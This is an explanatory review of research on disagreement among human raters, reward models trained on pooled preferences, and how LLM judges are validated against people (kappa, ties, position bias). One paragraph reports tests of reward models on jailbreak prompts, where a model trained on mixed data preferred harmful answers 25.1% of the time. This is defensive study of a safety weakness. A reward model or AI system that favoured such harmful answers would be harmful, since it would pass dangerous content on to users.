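Whatever the cause, a reward model should be less confident about a pair that divides people. Most reward models give each response a score r and use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of about 1.4 gives 0.8. Zhang and colleagues trained models of this kind on both datasets and tested them on held-out pairs. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.786 when the raters had agreed and 0.798 when they had diverged. Training on every rater's label lowered the averages to 0.669 and 0.663, but still didn't separate the two kinds of pair. On HelpSteer2, the majority-trained model's average was only slightly lower for divided pairs (0.722) than for agreed ones (0.751).

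Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each response, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single score. A pair looks divisive when the means are close and the spreads are wide. Zhang and colleagues compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the ordinary majority-trained model scored 0.458 and the alternative scored 0.615, with the same accuracy at predicting raters' choices. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicted the probability of each helpfulness score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, against 0.482, with slightly lower accuracy.

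Part of the gain comes from the ordinary models doing worse than guessing. A model with an AUROC of about 0.6 can help a developer choose pairs to review, but it would miss many of the pairs that divided raters. A wide predicted spread doesn't indicate whether the raters held different views or found the pair confusing.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what happens when a reward model ignores such differences. The paper defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the model, such as who the rater is, which criterion the rater applied, or a lapse of attention. If the lapses are random and affect every response in the same way, pooling everyone's comparisons does no harm, because the model still ranks responses by their average value to the raters.

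Other kinds of hidden context can change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count when it has unlimited data and every pair of responses is equally common. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the share of voters who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

Suppose that 51% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A.

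| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 0.745 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.245 |

The model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each response against itself, which changes the scores but not the order.) B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 49% of raters rank A last. But the developer never chose this rule, and without C in the data, A would come first with the same raters. Raters can also manipulate the result. If A's supporters falsely ranked B last, B's score would fall to 0.49 and A would win.

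Comparisons also leave out how much raters care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about the grants makes 80% of users worse off by one unit and the other 20% better off by ten. Mentioning them raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but the comparisons record only an 80–20 vote against it. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

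Sometimes the hidden context behind a disagreement is which question the rater was asked. Bai and colleagues asked raters to compare responses for helpfulness in some conversations and for harmfulness in others. A single reward model trained on both sets isn't given any information about which question each rater answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. They then trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, and judged each response by the low end of its distribution. This reduced the rate to 13.4% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

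A clearer question can also reduce disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they made a single overall comparison, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the apparent difference of opinion therefore probably came from how raters weighed the two criteria when the question combined them. Agreement also varies by criterion. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

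### Keeping more than one preference

Researchers who think that much of the disagreement is sincere propose pluralistic alignment, in which a model reflects the range of people's reasonable preferences instead of a single aggregate. Predicting a distribution of scores is one step towards this. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes reward models that adapt to individual users, because averaging over users who differ gives inaccurate rewards for some groups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that comparisons between two responses are not enough when raters' preferences differ in ways the data don't record.

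A simpler change is to stop forcing raters to choose. Two raters who find both responses acceptable, but have to pick one, may disagree without holding different views. A developer could instead collect each rater's response set, meaning all the answers the rater considers reasonable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 participants in Malaysia. The country's year of independence, for example, could be given as 1957 (for Malaya) or 1963 (when Malaysia was formed). For each of 107 prompts, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two participants, so training on a single preferred response would discard other acceptable ones.

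However, that 79% is about what chance would produce. The participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority approval. The figure therefore shows that the participants accepted responses readily, but not that they agreed on which ones were acceptable. Their written reasons are better evidence, since Chua and colleagues found coherent local, practical or cultural grounds for accepting some responses that a majority vote would discard.

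### Raters who disagree with themselves

Pluralistic methods assume that raters have preferences to represent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some answers don't express a preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Such an answer is neither an error in reporting a preference nor a minority view that a model ought to respect.

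Ghafouri and colleagues drew their evidence from two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same rater had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

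Neither figure quite measures test-retest consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item on a second occasion. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. Where the responses differed, the rater may simply have liked one better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In an appendix that uses a much larger pool and the same similarity threshold, it is 54.9% of 43,933 pairs.

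The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, which supply 392 of the 673, Ghafouri and colleagues think one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be a sign of careful reading. They consider the prompts equivalent in the other three, which makes those pairs a fairer test of consistency. In those three, raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with running a nuclear reactor dangerously. Gaps of more than 30 points were more common for the reactor prompts (24%) than for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs (5%), so how consistently people rate seems to depend on the subject.

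The clearest cases are 44 from PRISM in which a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the cases to the rater having no preference, 14 to preferences the rater made up on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

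The researchers judged these causes themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. Unsurprisingly, then, they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar content as "no preference". A careless click on the scale would look the same as having no preference. The 44 cases also can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent.

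Raters can also change their scores without changing their preferences. A rater who feels generous one day and scores both responses 20 points higher will still choose the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two actual responses is sometimes a more direct task than answering an abstract question, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their argument is strongest for political and moral judgements.

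Ghafouri and colleagues also report that dropping inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Their filter compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts, and did not use repeated answers. A rater who carefully separated mild privacy requests from serious ones could therefore look inconsistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, so keeping only them produced a stricter panel. The filter may have removed unreliable answers, but it may also have removed people with a more permissive opinion, much as CrowdTruth can discount a consistent minority. The researchers did not test whether the filter improves a reward model.

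### Data that would separate the causes

The basic requirement is to show some preference pairs to the same raters twice. In the earlier example with 73% agreement, raters who shared a preference but slipped 16% of the time would also agree with their own earlier choices 73% of the time. Raters with fixed but different tastes would repeat every choice. More generally, let p be a rater's probability of choosing response A from a given pair. If each answer is independent of the last, then on average

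test-retest consistency − agreement between raters = 2 × (variance of p across raters)

If all raters have the same probability of choosing A, the variance in that probability across raters is zero, however erratic their choices are. If raters repeated their own choices 85% of the time and agreed with each other 73% of the time, 15 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement would come from error or instability, and the other 12 from lasting differences between raters.

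Asking raters the same question twice doesn't distinguish an error from an unstable answer, because both change. To tell them apart, raters would have to see their two answers side by side and explain them, as the raters in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues did with their labels.

| Source of disagreement | The same rater's second answer | The rater's view of both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Often different | Withdraws one as a mistake |
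| Unstable answer | Often different | Can defend either, or neither |
| Lasting difference | Usually the same | Stands by the choice and gives a reason |

Raters can disagree consistently without having different values. One may interpret "helpful" as informative and another as supportive, or one may always pick the longer response. Asking raters for their reasons and having them rate each criterion separately would help with both problems. Reversing the order of the two responses when raters see them again would expose those who tend to pick whichever comes first.

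Widely used preference datasets rarely contain repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the first answer. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. A developer could then train one reward model on all the labels and another without the unstable ones, and check which better predicts the choices that new raters make consistently.

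## What agreement with people shows about an LLM judge

Developers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its labels with human raters' labels. The result is hard to interpret unless they also know how well the human raters agree with each other, and research on generated text has often not reported this. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, examined 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 whose human evaluations could have measured agreement, and only 24 (18%) reported it. Nine of the 24 used a coefficient that didn't suit the data, and three reported a kappa without saying which one.

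The reported values were also low. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.62, Fleiss' kappa 0.53 and Cohen's kappa 0.40, though each average covers at most five papers. Amidei and colleagues think much of this disagreement is legitimate variation in how people read, and they suggest reporting correlations as well. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never agree. A high correlation is therefore good enough for ranking systems, but not for deciding which responses pass a fixed mark.

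The same year, *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) described particularly high variation in how researchers carry out human evaluation. Reporting has improved since then, but unevenly. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers often omitted agreement values, especially when raters were evaluating models rather than building datasets.

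Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract this information, so they also had to validate an automated rater. Averaged over all categories, the model's alpha against labels that experts had settled on together was 0.606, compared with 0.585 between individual experts. Results varied widely by category, however. The model was noticeably worse than the experts at finding the agreement values themselves, which papers are said to omit. Its alpha for these was 0.603, compared with 0.897 between experts.

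### Where people disagree, models do too

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared models and people on tasks from 14 political science studies. The three authors and 13 language models labelled 100 texts from each study, using the same written instructions. Each task was a yes/no question, such as whether a text was about fiscal policy. Alpha among the authors ranged from −0.02 to 0.87 across tasks.

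| | Average alpha among people | Average alpha between each model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The last column leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. An alpha of 0.40 between a model and people would be disappointing on the first group of tasks but above the human level on the second.

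Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the first group of tasks, models matched one author's label about 89% of the time when the other two authors agreed, but only 66% when the other two disagreed. If mistakes were spread evenly over the texts, a split between two authors would not predict whether a model disagreed with the third, so some texts must be harder than others, either because they are ambiguous or because the right answer is easy to miss.

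Nakamura and colleagues favour ambiguity as the explanation. When they clarified the instructions for one task, alpha among the authors rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The authors might have agreed more anyway, because they had already labelled these texts and had written the new instructions. But agreement with people also rose for most of the recent models, which had no such advantage. This supports their explanation, although, as Aroyo and Welty pointed out, a rule can make raters agree on a bad label.

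Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models and people are "observationally equivalent" at this kind of work, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The human benchmark was three PhD students with no training for the tasks, and similar average agreement doesn't rule out a consistent bias in the models' labels. Classifying political texts is also a different task from grading model output.

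### Why 85% agreement can become a kappa below 0.5

The best-known evidence on grading comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers from different models and chose the better one or declared a tie. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more than people agreed with each other.

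LLM judges look much worse in *Reliability without Validity*, in which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three balanced labels (A, B and tie).

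The arithmetic doesn't support this. With chance agreement of one third, raw agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of 0.775. Even with two balanced labels, kappa would be 0.70. It would fall to 0.48 only if chance agreement were about 0.71, which with two labels would mean that one of them made up about 82% of the answers.

Ties are a more likely explanation. Norman and colleagues leave out items that people called ties when they calculate raw agreement, but they don't say they do so for kappa. If kappa includes the ties, the two figures are based on different sets of items. The results from Zheng and colleagues for the first question of each pair show how much difference including ties makes. The coefficients below use their figures for random agreement, which are 33% with ties and 50% without.

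| | Raw agreement, with ties | Coefficient | Raw agreement, without ties | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human rater | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Two human raters | 63% | 0.45 | 81% | 0.62 |

The coefficient of 0.49 with ties is within Norman and colleagues' range for kappa, and the 85% without ties matches the top of their range for raw agreement. Based on the vote counts, GPT-4 and the human rater disagreed in roughly 460 comparisons. In about 330 of those, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. In the other 130 or so, they picked opposite winners.

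A judge that never declares ties would produce the same pattern. Suppose people call a quarter of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly between A and B. The judge also splits its answers evenly between A and B, and it matches people on 85% of the pairs that have a human winner. Its agreement over all pairs is 0.75 × 0.85, or about 0.64. Chance agreement is 0.375, so kappa is 0.42.

RewardBench, one of the other two benchmarks, allows a further check because each of its pairs has one chosen and one rejected response, with no ties. All 21 kappas on RewardBench are within 0.05 of the value expected from chance correction with two balanced labels.

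Norman and colleagues are right that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. But a kappa of 0.45 on MT-Bench doesn't show that a judge is worse than a person, because the kappa between two human raters is about the same.

A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can still be worse than a perfect judge. If every pair without a tie has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes, two raters who agree 81% of the time would each be right about 89% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore agree with each of them about 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% is about halfway between the 81% for another human rater and the 89% for a perfect judge.

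These figures also depend on which models the judge compares. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people, with ties excluded, rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A validation set with many weak models will therefore overstate how well a judge can choose between two strong ones.

### Handling ties and abstentions

Some judges declare very few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 compared responses that users had already voted on, and called only 4.25% of the single-turn comparisons ties. It picked the same winner as the user 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times. A second method, which scored responses by the key facts they contained, picked the same winner 1,862 times and the opposite winner 817 times. Counting only comparisons where both the user and the method picked a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed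 with the user 68% of the time, and the fact-based method did so 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 had more matches overall because it picked more winners.

Counting any tie as agreement causes the opposite problem. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) had two LLM judges compare generated interviews. In one set of comparisons, the judges gave the same answer only 30.5% of the time, but agreement rose to 86.5% when a tie from either judge counted as agreement. Exactly one judge had therefore declared a tie in 56% of those comparisons. Across the whole study, one judge declared ties 32% of the time and the other 17%. Two judges who declared ties independently at those rates, and otherwise picked a winner at random, would agree about 72% of the time if ties counted as agreement.

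In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) reviewed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that few explained how they handled ties, refusals or invalid answers. In an example they constructed, a person and an LLM judge decide whether each of 100 responses meets a criterion, and either may answer that they can't assess it.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: can't assess |
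|---|---|---|---|
| Person: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Person: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Person: can't assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

There are at least three ways to calculate kappa from this table.

| Treatment of "can't assess" | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the item if either abstained | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

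The first kappa measures agreement on the items that both the judge and the person answered. A judge could raise this figure by abstaining on difficult items, so it needs to appear beside the share of items the judge answered. The second suits a system that treats an abstention as a failure. The third also measures whether the judge abstains on the same items as people.

Even without abstentions, reporting several statistics can give a false impression of independent support. Rao and Callison-Burch show that for yes/no labels, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are equal (using the version of Kendall's that corrects for ties). Spearman's, for example, is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, and converting yes/no labels to ranks only shifts and rescales them, which doesn't affect the correlation.

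Kappa equals this correlation when the judge and the person say yes equally often, and is closer to zero than the correlation when they don't. In the opening example, where the two raters said yes to 60% and 40% of responses, the correlation is 0.67 and kappa is 0.615. A gap between the correlation and kappa is therefore a sign that the judge is stricter or more lenient than people, but a developer needs the full table of labels, or at least the two yes rates, to tell which.

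### Consistent answers from a biased judge

Repeating questions reveals slips and unstable opinions in human raters. It reveals less about an LLM judge set to minimise randomness, because the judge will usually repeat its answer, good or bad. Norman and colleagues ran judges three to five times on the same comparisons, at the least random setting. On MT-Bench, the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest consistency, with an alpha of 0.992.

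Yet reversing the order of the two responses changed Qwen's verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of pairs in JudgeBench, the third benchmark. Qwen also had the largest position bias of any judge, 0.192, which Norman and colleagues measured as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first response won. Without ties, a judge that changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs could have a bias of at most about 0.095, so something besides position, such as ties, probably contributed to the larger figure.

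The best judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better. Reversing the order changed fewer than 4% of their verdicts on either benchmark. These are models from spring 2026, and Norman and colleagues switched off or limited their reasoning where possible, so the figures may not apply to newer judges or to the same judges with full reasoning.

Position bias can also inflate agreement with people. RewardBench's standard loading procedure puts the preferred response first in every pair. A judge that always picked the first response would reach 100% raw agreement without reading either response. Kappa would be 0 for every judge because the correct label never varies. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order.

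Zheng and colleagues suggest running the judge on each pair in both orders and declaring a tie if the results conflict. This stops position from deciding the winner, but it creates more ties, so how a developer counts ties matters more.

### Agreeing with people and recognising correct answers

Even an unbiased judge that agrees with people may be poor at a different task. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same raw agreement with people on MT-Bench, 0.841 and 0.848. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise the objectively correct response, they scored 0.664 and 0.956. By kappa, Llama ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who validated both judges only on people's preferences would have little reason to expect this gap.

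An early experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests one way this can happen. They asked GPT-4 to grade answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but GPT-4 often copied the mistake in the answer it was grading. Failures fell to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem without seeing the answers, then gave it that solution as a reference.

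### When more than one label is reasonable

All these comparisons treat the label a person chose as the one the judge should have chosen. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a mistake when raters consider several labels reasonable but have to pick one.

Suppose raters are deciding whether a chatbot's reply is condescending. Of these raters, 40% think only "yes" is reasonable, 20% think only "no" is, and the other 40% would accept either. If everyone in this last group switches from "no" to "yes", the share of "yes" labels rises from 40% to 80%, and the majority label changes although nobody's opinion has. A small difference in the instructions, such as "if in doubt, say yes", could cause this.

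A judge can lose agreement with people because it chooses differently when raters would accept either answer. For example, 40% of raters might accept only "yes", 20% only "no", and 40% either. If the raters who accept either pick "yes" and the judge says "no", the judge disagrees with 80% of the chosen labels, though 60% of raters would have accepted its answer. Guerdan and colleagues found that developers could select a worse judge by validating against forced choices than by validating against response sets, which record every answer a rater finds acceptable.

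MT-Bench offers some evidence that this happens. When human raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. The raters said yes in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. When they kept their choice, they apparently often found both verdicts defensible. Some raters may have deferred to a fluent explanation, so these figures measure response sets only imperfectly.

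A developer who collects response sets still has to decide how to use them. A filter meant to catch anything a majority could reasonably call condescending should flag the reply in the example, because 80% of raters accept "yes", but a filter meant to act only when a majority rules out "no" should not flag it, because only 40% rule "no" out. Response sets also become uninformative if raters accept almost every answer, since nearly any judge would then appear to do well.

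### Comparing the judge with a left-out rater

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) keep ordinary labels but test whether the judge matches a group of raters as well as another member of the group does, rather than requiring a fixed level of agreement.

The test leaves out one human rater at a time. For each item, it compares how closely the judge and the left-out rater match the remaining raters. Suppose the judge is closer on 15 of 100 items, the left-out rater is closer on 10, and they are equally close on 75. Then the judge is at least as close as the rater on 90% of items, and the rater is at least as close as the judge on 85%.

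Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the test subtracts an allowance from the human figure. With an allowance of 10 percentage points, the judge's 90% would have to be significantly above 75%. The test repeats this for every rater and corrects for multiple comparisons. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

This is a fairer standard than 0.8 for tasks where people's agreement with each other is below 0.8. It also avoids measuring the judge against a majority vote while measuring individuals against each other. That would favour the judge, because a majority vote is usually less noisy than one person's labels.

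However, the standard is only as good as the raters. If they all labelled at random, a judge that did the same would match them as well as any left-out rater, and with the allowance and enough items it would pass. Similarly, if all the raters share a bias, a judge with the same bias would pass easily, while a judge without it might fail.
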